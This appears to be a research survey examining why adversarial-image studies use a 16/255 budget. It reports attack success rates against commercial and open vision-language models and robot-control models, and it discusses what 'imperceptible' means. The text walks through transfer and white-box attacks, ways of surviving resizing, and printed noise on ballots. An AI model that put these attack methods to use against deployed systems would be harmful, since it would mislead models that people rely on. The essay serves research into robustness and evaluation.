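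### A judgement by eye

Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* tested whether an adversarial image still fools a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. The paper first compared attack methods on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell to almost zero at 128, where the noise made pictures unrecognisable even to people. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at smaller budgets but stopped improving at around 48.

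"Adversarial examples in the physical world" used budgets of 16 or less in its remaining experiments because perturbations of this size are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and attacks within the limit still caused a significant number of errors.

The second reason does not single out 16, because Kurakin and colleagues' attacks also worked at much smaller budgets and at 32. The choice therefore depended on the first reason, which was their own impression. They cited no study of viewers to support it, and they did not say who had looked at the images, on what screen or for how long. Their wording also allows for visible noise, so they did not claim that 16 is the limit of invisibility.

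Their introduction may have encouraged that reading by describing an adversarial example as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original, a stricter standard than the one they later applied to the budget. The difference hardly mattered for the experiment, which tested whether the attack would still work after the images were printed and photographed.

### From attacks to training

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used the same limit for adversarial training, a defence in which the developer attacks some of the images during training so that the model learns to classify them correctly anyway. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way on ImageNet, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions.

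A model trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image. They got the best results from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, with minus signs dropped and the distribution cut off at 16, or two standard deviations. Under this distribution, the average budget is about 5.8, and about 72% of budgets are below 8. The reason they gave for the range was that it worked best in training, not that the changes were hard to see. They tested the finished model at 2, 4, 8 and 16.

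Others copied the recipe for very different images. *PixelDefend* (2017), a study of defences, kept the standard deviation of 8 and the cut-off at 16 for CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. Inception v3 usually takes photographs of 299 by 299, which have 87 times as many pixels. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, *PixelDefend* used a standard deviation of 8 or 25, which put the cut-off at 16 or 50.

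In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that the adversarially trained Inception v3 was weaker than it had seemed. They also trained new models on perturbations computed on several other networks. Their tests used a budget of 16/256, which is 15.94 on the 0–255 scale, and a note they added in 2020 gives 16/255. The budget was well justified here, because an attacker who wants to show that a defence fails at what it was built to do has to stay within the limit it was trained for. They did not present the limit as a realistic picture of security, and wrote that robustness under the l-infinity norm is "of course not an end-goal for secure ML".

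### The 2017 competition

The competition took place at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

As Kurakin and colleagues describe in their competition report, the evaluation worked as follows:

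1. The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget, chosen at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 over 255.
2. Each attack received a batch and its budget and had 500 seconds to alter the images.
3. The organisers clipped every altered image to the budget, so a program gained nothing by exceeding it.
4. Each defence labelled the altered images. An untargeted attack earned a point for every wrong label, a targeted attack for every label that matched its target, and a defence for every correct label.

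Teams could develop their programs on 1,000 published images, while the organisers kept the 5,000 images for the final round secret. They wanted pictures that no team could have tuned its program to, so they collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled the photographs using a classifier trained on ImageNet and checked the labels by hand.

The 5,000 final images made 50 batches, and only about a quarter of these were expected to have the full budget of 16. The expected average budget was 10. The winning team's scores of 78% for untargeted and 40% for targeted attacks therefore combine results from four budgets and are not success rates at 16. In their account of the evaluation, the organisers list the four values but do not explain why they chose them or stopped at 16.

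The winners, Dong and colleagues, adjusted their targeted entry to the budget, using two surrogate models and 40 steps when it was below 8, and five surrogates and 20 steps otherwise. But in the paper on their momentum method, they set the budget to 16, the largest of the competition's four, in all the main experiments, again without giving a reason. They also based the limit for their l2 attacks on this budget. They set it to 16√N, where N is the number of colour values, which is the length of a perturbation that moves every value by 16.

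In one experiment they did vary the budget, from 1 to 40. They noted that attacks with momentum reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation, which is "more visually indistinguishable for humans". They thus treated visibility as a matter of degree, with no threshold at 16.

Later researchers reused both the winning attack and the competition's test. Zhao and colleagues describe momentum as widely adopted in transfer attacks, and their own 2026 method includes a version of it. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the final evaluation on the three best defences and three of the official baselines, with 5,000 images, 50 batches and the same four random budgets. Their method, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for the winning momentum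 attack. In the official competition results, the momentum attack averaged 64.2% on these six models. Xie and colleagues attribute the 2.2-point difference to the random draw of budgets.

### A citation for "imperceptible"

Xie and colleagues used a budget of 15, not 16, in their main experiments. They described it as "still imperceptible for human observers" and cited *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015).

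Luo and colleagues were mainly studying a defence in which the classifier uses only part of the image. Before testing it, they scaled perturbations to different sizes and looked at a few hundred of the resulting images to get a rough idea of when the changes become visible. For sign attacks, they put that point at about 15. They also examined an older attack that concentrates its changes on the main object. Its changes became slightly visible in almost all cases when the average change exceeded 15, but by then the largest change was about 100.

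They called visibility subjective and their figures "a rough estimation from qualitative observations", and warned that the values depend heavily on the image and the network. They did not report a controlled test with viewers.

The 2015 paper therefore supports nearly the opposite of what Xie and colleagues cited it for. It gives 15 as roughly the smallest budget at which a sign perturbation can be seen, whereas they presented 15 as a budget at which the perturbation is still invisible. On a charitable reading, 15 is borderline, since Luo and colleagues describe larger changes as only slightly perceptible. But the estimate is too rough to distinguish 15 from 12 or 18.

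The two papers also used different attacks and images. The sign perturbations in the 2015 paper were spread evenly, with an average change about as large as the maximum. An attack with many small steps usually leaves many values short of the limit, so its images at a budget of 15 may look cleaner. But Luo and colleagues worked with smaller pictures (224 or 227 pixels wide, against 299) and with other networks, and they had said that the network matters. Xie and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen pairs of original and altered images and concluded, again by their own judgement, that the changes were imperceptible.

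The findings of Luo and colleagues and of the 2016 paper on printed images nevertheless agree fairly well. Both groups looked at their own altered images and found that noise starts to show in some pictures at a budget of around 15 or 16. This is weak evidence that 16 is near the edge of visibility for sign attacks on photographs, but not that it is safely below that edge.

### Other budgets and the reasons for them

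Researchers using MNIST often allow a budget of 0.3, or about 77 levels, as Mądry and colleagues did in the tests described above. Ink can still be told from no ink at this size, because black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7. A program can restore the digit by turning everything below 0.5 black and everything above it white. Tramèr and colleagues call MNIST peculiar because this simple rule makes a model about as robust as adversarial training does. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn the whole picture a uniform grey, and no reader or classifier could recover the digit, so MNIST has a natural upper limit that photographs lack. A change of 77 levels is hard to miss on a plain black background, so the 0.3 budget cannot be justified as invisible.

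Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that work on defences has concentrated on 8/255 for many years. Keeping to one budget lets developers of defences see whether a new model improves on older ones.

The number 16 also appears on CIFAR-10, as an upper limit. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures a model's accuracy over a range of budgets, with two end points. The first is 16, on the grounds that larger perturbations are visible, and the second is 30, on the grounds that people would no longer recognise the object beyond that. The paper supports both with a set of sample images, and describes the change at 16 as "barely detectable". It also places anything above 16 outside the scope of adversarial examples,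 which makes them hard to see by definition, since the changes it considers visible are excluded.

According to *Seeking Flat Minima*, earlier transfer attacks on classifiers commonly used 16/255, while recent ones have shifted to 8/255 and even 4/255. The paper uses 4/255 as its main setting because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255, and a smaller budget separates good methods from better ones.

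The same paper shows how the budget affects an automatic detector of altered images. The detector's score is how often it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over ten attacks, the score barely changed when the budget was halved from 16 to 8, going from 0.945 to 0.942, but it fell to 0.862 at a budget of 4.

A follow-up competition in 2018 had no fixed budget. Instead, each attack searched for the smallest change that would fool a particular model (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). Kurakin was again among the organisers. An attack could show the model up to 1,000 trial versions of each image and see which label it gave. The attack's score was the median l2 distance between the originals and the altered images, and lower was better. The organisers used the median so that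 a few extreme cases could not dominate the score. An attack that needed distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 4 and 10 on five images would score 1.2. When an attack failed on an image, the organisers counted a plain grey image as its result.

The 2018 rules gave credit for small changes. In the 2017 competition, an attack that could have fooled a defence with a change of 4 scored no higher on a batch with a budget of 16 than one that needed all 16. The 2018 rules also meant that the organisers didn't have to decide which changes people can see, although neither an l2 distance nor an l-infinity budget measures visibility.

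The 2018 approach would not work for a pure transfer attack. To find the smallest successful change, an attacker has to see how the target responds and stop when it makes a mistake. A transfer attacker computes the whole image on surrogates without seeing those responses, so they have no reason to use less than the full budget. Research on transfer attacks therefore needs a limit, though it need not be 16.

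### Why attacks on vision-language models still use 16

Vision-language models, which include most current chatbots, take images and text as input and answer in words. Attacks on them have largely kept the budget of 16/255, while some work on classifiers has moved to smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 and describe such attacks as subtle changes that remain "imperceptible to humans". Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also use 16/255.

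*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses the same default in tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also tests 32/255, which it describes as "far above the conventional imperceptibility regime". In 2016, a budget of 16 meant a little noise that people might or might not see. Researchers now treat it as part of an established range of invisible changes, so "conventional" is accurate, but the judgements behind it were informal.

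A method's success rate depends heavily on the budget, which gives researchers a practical reason to stay with 16. In the same 2026 paper, the attack succeeded in 60.0% of cases at 16/255 and 28.3% at 8/255. A team that switched to 8 on its own would seem to have a much weaker method than its competitors, unless it also reran their attacks at 8.

A shared budget is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison. Xie et al. and Dong et al. both computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, with budgets only one level apart, yet their results for the same three attacks differ considerably.

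| | Dong and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16 | 15 |
| Test images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Step size of BIM and MI-FGSM | 1.6 | 1 |
| Steps of BIM and MI-FGSM | 10 | 18 or 19 |
| Transfer success, FGSM | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| Transfer success, BIM | 22.8% | 14.8% |
| Transfer success, MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 36.6% |

The budget explains only a small part of the difference. Dong and colleagues found that transfer success rises roughly linearly with the budget. If it rose in proportion, lowering the budget from 16 to 15 would reduce MI-FGSM's 48.8% by about 3 points, but the actual difference is 12. The rest must come from the images, the step settings or other details.

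Comparability is therefore a good reason to include 16 among the budgets tested. Papers often also call changes of this size "imperceptible", more likely out of habit. The 2019 survey of pixel norms described earlier found a similar habit in the choice of norm.

Researchers can report results at 16/255 for comparison with earlier work without calling the changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports results at 2, 4, 8 and 16 over 255, with 8/255 as the main setting. It measures the change with LPIPS, a computed score of how different two images look, where 0 means no difference. The altered images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the originals as high-quality JPEG files and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper concludes that the change is comparable to a minor edit, but notes that it was perceptible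 on close inspection in a minority of images. It makes "no claim of invisibility", even though its main budget is half the usual one.

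## What attacks achieve at budgets of 4, 8 and 16

White-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, frequently succeed against open vision-language models and robot controllers at a budget of 8, and sometimes at 4 or less. Transfer attacks usually need a larger budget, and its size depends on the target. At a budget of 8, the same attack succeeded on 98% of images against one commercial model and on about half against others.

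### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. They took 100 photographs from the 2017 competition's image set and paired each with a target picture. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters the photograph until several surrogate models treat it as similar to the target. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored how well each description matched the target, and a score of 0.3 or more counted as a success.

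In the main test, at a budget of 16, the attack succeeded on 60% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A separate test, which did not include Claude, compared five attacks at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. Each cell in the table gives the three success rates in that order, in percent.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
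|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| SSA-CWA | 4 / 2 / 11 | 2 / 7 / 12 | 5 / 5 / 13 | 1 / 2 / 10 | 1 / 7 / 26 |
| AnyAttack | 0 / 3 / 28 | 0 / 5 / 19 | 2 / 7 / 22 | 1 / 9 / 34 | 1 / 9 / 49 |
| M-Attack | 4 / 23 / 40 | 8 / 18 / 40 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 9 / 47 / 88 | 24 / 75 / 95 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 13 / 44 / 68 | 20 / 51 / 64 | 19 / 49 / 58 | 20 / 69 / 94 | 57 / 98 / 100 |

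At a budget of 4, no attack exceeded 20% on the three GPT-6 models, but M-Attack-V2 reached 57% on Grok 4.7. Cutting the budget from 16 to 8 lowered M-Attack-V2's score by 2 points on Grok and by 9 to 25 points on the other models. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether viewers could spot the changes at budgets of 8 and 16, but they did not test this at 4.

The success rates at 16 vary between the paper's own tests of M-Attack-V2:

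| Test at a budget of 16 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 100 pairs | 60% | 61% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| Budget comparison, 100 pairs | 68% | 64% | 58% | 94% | 100% |
| Larger test, 1,000 pairs | 53% | 52% | 61% | 88% | 97% |

With 100 pairs, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Most of the differences are within that range, but the 18-point gap for GPT-6 Luna is harder to attribute to chance, and the paper does not explain it. The larger test has a margin of about 3 points and gives the best estimates. In that test, the attack succeeded just over half the time on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

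A "success" here can also be a loose match. At budgets of 16, 8 and 4, GPT-6 Astra's description contained all of the target's keywords in 21%, 13% and 4% of cases, and at least a quarter of them in 79%, 55% and 32%. Some of these partial matches are coincidences, since AttackVLM, which almost never succeeded, still produced partial matches in 12% to 14% of cases at every budget.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. At a budget of 16, Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates of 99% on GPT-4o and 96% to 100% on GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. The GPT-6 models are much more resistant. On Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different judge model scored the older systems, so small differences mean little, but the changes for GPT-6 and Claude are large.

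### Why several budgets say more than one

The success rate of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol rises by 31 points between budgets of 4 and 8, or nearly 8 points per level, but by only 13 points between 8 and 16, or less than 2 per level. On Grok 4.7, it is above 50% by 4 and close to its maximum by 8. The success rate of the older M-Attack on GPT-6.1 Sol rises steadily, by 2.5 to 3 points per level up to 16.

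A useful summary of such a curve is the budget at which it crosses 50%. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives these estimates:

| Target | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Below 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | Above 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | Above 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | Above 16 |

The differences among the three GPT-6 models are too small to rank them, given the margin of error. But on Grok, M-Attack-V2 has a clear advantage at a budget of 4, where it scored 57% and the other attack scored 24%. At 16 the gap was only 100% to 95%, because both attacks were close to the maximum score.

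A small budget can also hide differences between attacks. At a budget of 8, AnyAttack succeeded on 3% of pairs for GPT-6 Astra and looked little better than AttackVLM. At 16, it succeeded on 28%, while AttackVLM stayed at 2%.

Comparing attacks at different budgets can make the weaker one look stronger. M-Attack at a budget of 16 succeeded on 40% of pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, twice the rate of M-Attack-V2 at 4, but M-Attack-V2 did better at every budget where both were tested.

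Every altered image allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 8 and 16, so a larger budget cannot lower the success rate of an attacker who searches perfectly. If a measured success rate falls as the budget grows, as SSA-CWA's did on GPT-6 Astra between 4 and 8, the cause is chance or a poor search. A success at 4 also proves that the attacker did not need 16 for that image.

Using more of the budget did not guarantee more success, because the pattern of the changes mattered more than their average size. M-Attack-V2 changed each colour value by an average of about 3.3 levels at a budget of 4, 5.9 at 8 and 9.9 at 16. SSA-CWA uses nearly the full budget, yet at 16 it succeeded on only 11% to 13% of pairs for the GPT-6 models.

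### White-box attacks on open models

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, with full access to both. They used 469 pairs of photographs, each pairing a source object, such as a dog, with a target object, such as a cat. The attack was meant to make the model report the target object instead of the source object. It changed the source photograph until the model's internal representation of it resembled that of the target photograph.

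Their test was stricter than a similarity score. They asked the model to name the main object, then asked whether the target object was present and whether the source object was. An attack counted as complete replacement only if the model named the target as the main object and answered that the target was present and the source was not. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

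| Budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

Complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72% at a budget of 16, only 8 percentage points more than at a budget of 8. At a budget of 4, the model's output often mixed the two pictures. One output described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original dog photograph.

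Zhang and colleagues ran two other attacks for comparison. The first pushed the model directly towards answering with the target's name, and its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24% as the budget rose from 4 to 16. The second, adapted from an existing method called PA-Attack, did not achieve complete replacement on images at any budget, although at 16 it made the model deny the source object in 31% of cases.

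The tables do not show how the model answers about unaltered photographs, but PA-Attack had so little effect at a budget of 1 that its results there give a rough idea. The model wrongly confirmed the target in 8.1% of cases and denied the source in 0.4%. Ordinary mistakes therefore explain little of the corresponding rates of 80.6% and 38.2% at a budget of 4.

An attacker could also exceed these rates. A variant of the attack that matched only some of the model's internal features reached 50.1% complete replacement at a budget of 4, compared with 38.2% for the main version.

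Attacks on video needed even smaller changes. On 128 pairs of five-second clips, Zhang and colleagues achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at a budget of 1 and 63.3% at a budget of 2. The clips came from a different dataset from the photographs, so the difference may not be due to video alone. The researchers also altered only the frames the model would sample, and stored those frames without loss.

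The white-box attack succeeded 64.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL at a budget of 8, while M-Attack-V2 achieved 98% on Grok 4.7 by transfer. This difference doesn't show that transfer attacks are stronger, because the models differ and only the white-box test required the model to deny the source object. If confirming the target is enough, the white-box attack also succeeds 98% of the time at a budget of 8.

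Transfer attacks usually need a larger budget than white-box attacks because the attacker does not know the target model's gradients. Suppose an image fools the model once the score for the target class has risen by 3. If a white-box perturbation raises that score by 1 for each level of budget, a budget of 3 is enough. If a perturbation computed on surrogates raises it by only 0.3 per level, the attacker needs a budget of 10.

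### Robot control

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Each figure is based on 600 attempts.

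| Change to the camera image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 51 levels | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, budget of 8 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer) |
| PGD with ten steps, budget of 8 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 7.5 points under random noise, although most of that noise was far larger than 8 levels. It lost 78 points after ten gradient steps within a budget of 8, but only 13 after a single FGSM step. RD-VLA also failed under random noise, so its collapse under PGD is partly due to a general sensitivity to disturbed images.

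These are mostly white-box attacks that change the camera image digitally. Trinh and colleagues warn that failure under PGD does not show that a printed pattern or another physical object would have the same effect.

The origin of a more dramatic result at a budget of 16 is doubtful. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, writes that a PGD attack at 16/255 cuts the robot model OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from above 95% to below 5%. Tai credits this to Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. But their main experiments placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view, with no limit of 16 on how far its pixels could differ from the original scene.

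The models that Wang and colleagues tested also could not have fallen from above 95%, because without an attack they completed between 54% and 88% of tasks, depending on the task group. The patches raised the failure rate to 100% in simulation, which shows that the models are vulnerable to patches but does not give a success rate for a budget of 16.

Tai also ran PGD attacks on OpenVLA, but measured how far the predicted movement shifted rather than whether the robot completed its task. The average shift was 0.72 at the smallest budget, 2, and 0.92 at 16, an increase of only 28% for eight times the budget. The claimed collapse at 16 is plausible given Trinh and colleagues' results at 8, but it remains unconfirmed.

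### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training reduces these success rates, but an attack with a budget of 4 can still leave a model trained this way wrong on most images. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, which matches images with text, to classify ImageNet photographs. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 22.4% with their best method and 0% with WiSE-FT, an adaptation method without adversarial training.

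At a budget of 4, even the better model classified only 22.4% of the attacked images correctly, though it would have got some of the others wrong without the attack. Its worst-case accuracy at 8 or 16 can be no higher, because those budgets allow every image that a budget of 4 allows. A stronger attack at 4 might lower its accuracy further.

Making a model resistant to attacks can reduce its ordinary performance. TeCoA, an earlier method of adversarial training for CLIP, reached 38.75% accuracy in classifying images without further training on the task, compared with 60.40% for WiSE-FT. Chopra and colleagues designed their method to reduce this loss. It scored 57.0% on unattacked images unlike the training data, almost the same as the original CLIP's 57.4%.

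### Compression, resizing and image size

Compression and resizing can weaken a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on three older models after saving the altered images as JPEG files at quality 75. They also tried purification, in which an image-generating model adds noise to the image and then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

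| Processing, with a budget of 16 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Mild purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression made little difference to the attack's success rate on two of the models and lowered it by 15 points on the third. Strong purification nearly stopped the attack, but Zhao and colleagues note that purification at this strength comes close to generating a new image. A service that used it on every upload would probably remove real detail from the images too.

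These tests all used a budget of 16. Smaller perturbations are probably more fragile, because JPEG rounding does not shrink with the budget. For their white-box attack, Zhang and colleagues saved each altered photograph without loss, at a size the model would not need to change. They did not test compression or resizing, so their 38.2% at a budget of 4 applies to images that arrive intact. The results on commercial models already include the effect of any resizing the providers do.

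The effect of resizing depends on the pattern. Suppose that a system halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, and that every value has moved by 16:

- If all four pixels in a block moved in the same direction, the average also moves by 16.
- If the directions are random, the average typically moves by about 8.
- If the changes form a fine checkerboard, they cancel out completely.

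All three patterns use the full budget of 16, but after resizing, the model would receive changes of 16, about 8 and 0. An attacker who knows how the system resizes images can include that step when computing the gradient and avoid patterns that cancel.

Some resizing methods can increase a perturbation beyond its budget, though averaging can't. Bicubic interpolation, a common way to enlarge images, gives some neighbouring pixels a negative weight. In one standard version, the weights halfway between pixels are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, a perturbation of 16 grows to 16 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 25 levels at some points, unless it is clipped to the colour scale.

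Image size also affects what an attacker can do with a given budget. A larger image has more values to change, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this favours the attacker when the model also reads the image at the larger size. They gave PA-Attack larger images than they gave their own method, but PA-Attack still failed.

If the system first shrinks the image by averaging, the extra pixels don't strengthen the attack under the linear approximation, because each has a proportionally smaller gradient. The number of pixels in the model's input therefore matters more than the number in the file.

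## What "imperceptible" can mean, and the argument from the budget

Attack success rates describe what a perturbation does to a model. Papers often add that the perturbation is imperceptible, which is a claim about people, and the word covers at least six different claims:

- Indistinguishable: a viewer who has the original alongside and looks for a difference cannot find one.
- Undetectable: a viewer who looks for signs of alteration, without having the original, cannot tell whether the picture has changed.
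- Unnoticed: a viewer with no reason for suspicion does not see the change.
- Dismissed: the viewer sees the change but takes it for something ordinary, such as camera noise.
- Content-preserving: people still say that the picture shows the same thing.
- Without effect: the change makes no difference to anything people see, feel or choose.

Each claim depends on the viewer, the screen and the time allowed. A change that nobody finds on a phone in two seconds may be obvious on a large monitor.

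Researchers have used "imperceptible" for several of these claims. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that evaluates CT scans, a change is imperceptible if it is content-preserving, meaning that people would still classify and locate what the scan shows in the same way. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied attacks on software that reads paper ballots. They wanted noise that a voter inspecting the ballot would either miss or see without suspecting tampering. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) confines changes of up to 16 levels to a horizontal band, like the caption strip of a meme, that covers 22% of the picture's height, in the hope that viewers will take the band for an ordinary edit. The paper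 includes no formal study with viewers.

Computed measures of image quality divide along similar lines. Some scores compare the altered image with the original, which represents a side-by-side comparison, while others rate the altered image alone, as a viewer without the original would have to. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both kinds in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. An attack can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

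### Which claims follow from which

"Without effect" is the strongest of the six meanings. If a viewer found a change, noticed it or misread the picture because of it, the change would have had an effect. A change without effect is therefore also indistinguishable, undetectable, unnoticed and content-preserving. A viewer can't dismiss it, though, because they would have to see it first.

An indistinguishable change is also undetectable and unnoticed under the same viewing conditions. Viewers who cannot find it with the original beside them will not find it without the original, and neither will people who are not looking for it.

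A change that viewers cannot detect in an image on its own may still be easy to distinguish when they compare the image with the original. A slightly brighter photograph may look normal until someone puts the original next to it. A change that viewers do not notice may also be easy to detect once they look for it, just as readers can miss a misspelling that they would find at once if asked to proofread the page.

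An undetectable change can still be visible. If an attacker adds grain to a photograph taken at night, a viewer may see the grain but be unable to tell whether it came from the attacker or the camera. Calling a change "undetectable" implies only that an unsuspecting viewer will miss it or dismiss it.

A content-preserving change can still be obvious. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog if someone writes "ALTERED" across the sky. A change that viewers notice but dismiss may also fail to preserve the content. For example, a reader may attribute the specks on an invoice to the scanner and then misread a 3 as an 8.

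### Five test cases

The table shows how the six claims apply to five cases, all within a budget of 16. "Grain" means every colour value moves up or down by 16 at random. The entries are predictions for an ordinary viewer at a desktop screen, and no study has tested them.

| Case | Indistinguishable | Undetectable | Unnoticed | Dismissed | Content-preserving | Without effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
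| Uniform brightening by 16 | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Grain on a clear sky | No | Unlikely | Sometimes | Often | Yes | No |
| The same grain on foliage | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | If noticed | Yes | Unknown |
| Grain on a scanned document | No | Perhaps | Rarely | Often | Unless the print is tiny | No |
| A picture no person will look at | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture | Yes | – | – | Yes |

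Brightening every pixel by 16 raises a mid-grey of 128 to 144, which makes a standard (sRGB) screen give off nearly 30% more light at that point. Anyone who flips between the two versions will see the difference, but to someone who sees only the brighter one, it looks as if it was taken with a slightly longer exposure.

Whether a perturbation is undetectable depends on the picture as well as the perturbation. The same perturbation can be easier to see in a clear sky than among leaves. Neighbouring colour values in the sky are almost equal, so the perturbation is the only texture there, whereas neighbouring values among leaves often differ by more than 16 already. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives texture in a uniform background such as the sky as its example of a highly salient perturbation.

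On a scanned page, white paper has a value of 255 and cannot get any brighter, so the attack lowers half of the values to 239 and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper becomes speckled and, on average, 8 levels darker. Most readers expect specks from a scanner, but the specks may mean something else to a person whose job is to look for tampering, or in a place where marks carry meaning. In one attack that Kamal and colleagues describe, a compromised printer adds noise to the empty bubble beside a candidate's name so that the software counts it as filled in. A voter who sees the noise will probably carry on unless they take it for a mark rather than poor printing.

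The last case is becoming more common. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that interpret images at scale, for example to extract product information from websites. If no person opens a picture, the change goes unnoticed, whether the budget is 16/255 or 160/255. That doesn't make it undetectable, because an investigator who opens the file later may spot it easily.

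### Influence without notice

A change can influence people who do not notice it. The evidence comes from experiments that began with visible changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether perturbations computed on neural networks also mislead people. They rejected defining adversarial examples as imperceptible, arguing that this would rule out adversarial examples for humans, because changing a person's classification changes what that person perceives.

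Elsayed and colleagues seated 38 participants 61 cm from a screen in a dimly lit room. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by high-contrast random patterns for a fifth of a second. The participants then pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers chose a budget of 32/255 so that people could notice the change on the screen but would still name the right object if they had unlimited time.

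Any noise might cause errors in such a short glimpse, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down. This keeps its size and almost all of its statistics but breaks its alignment with the picture. Participants made more errors with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who later republished the experiment as the first of a series, reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

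Another test, with a budget of 40, gave participants a choice of two answers, both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the attack's target class more than half the time. Noise that merely made the pictures harder to see would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

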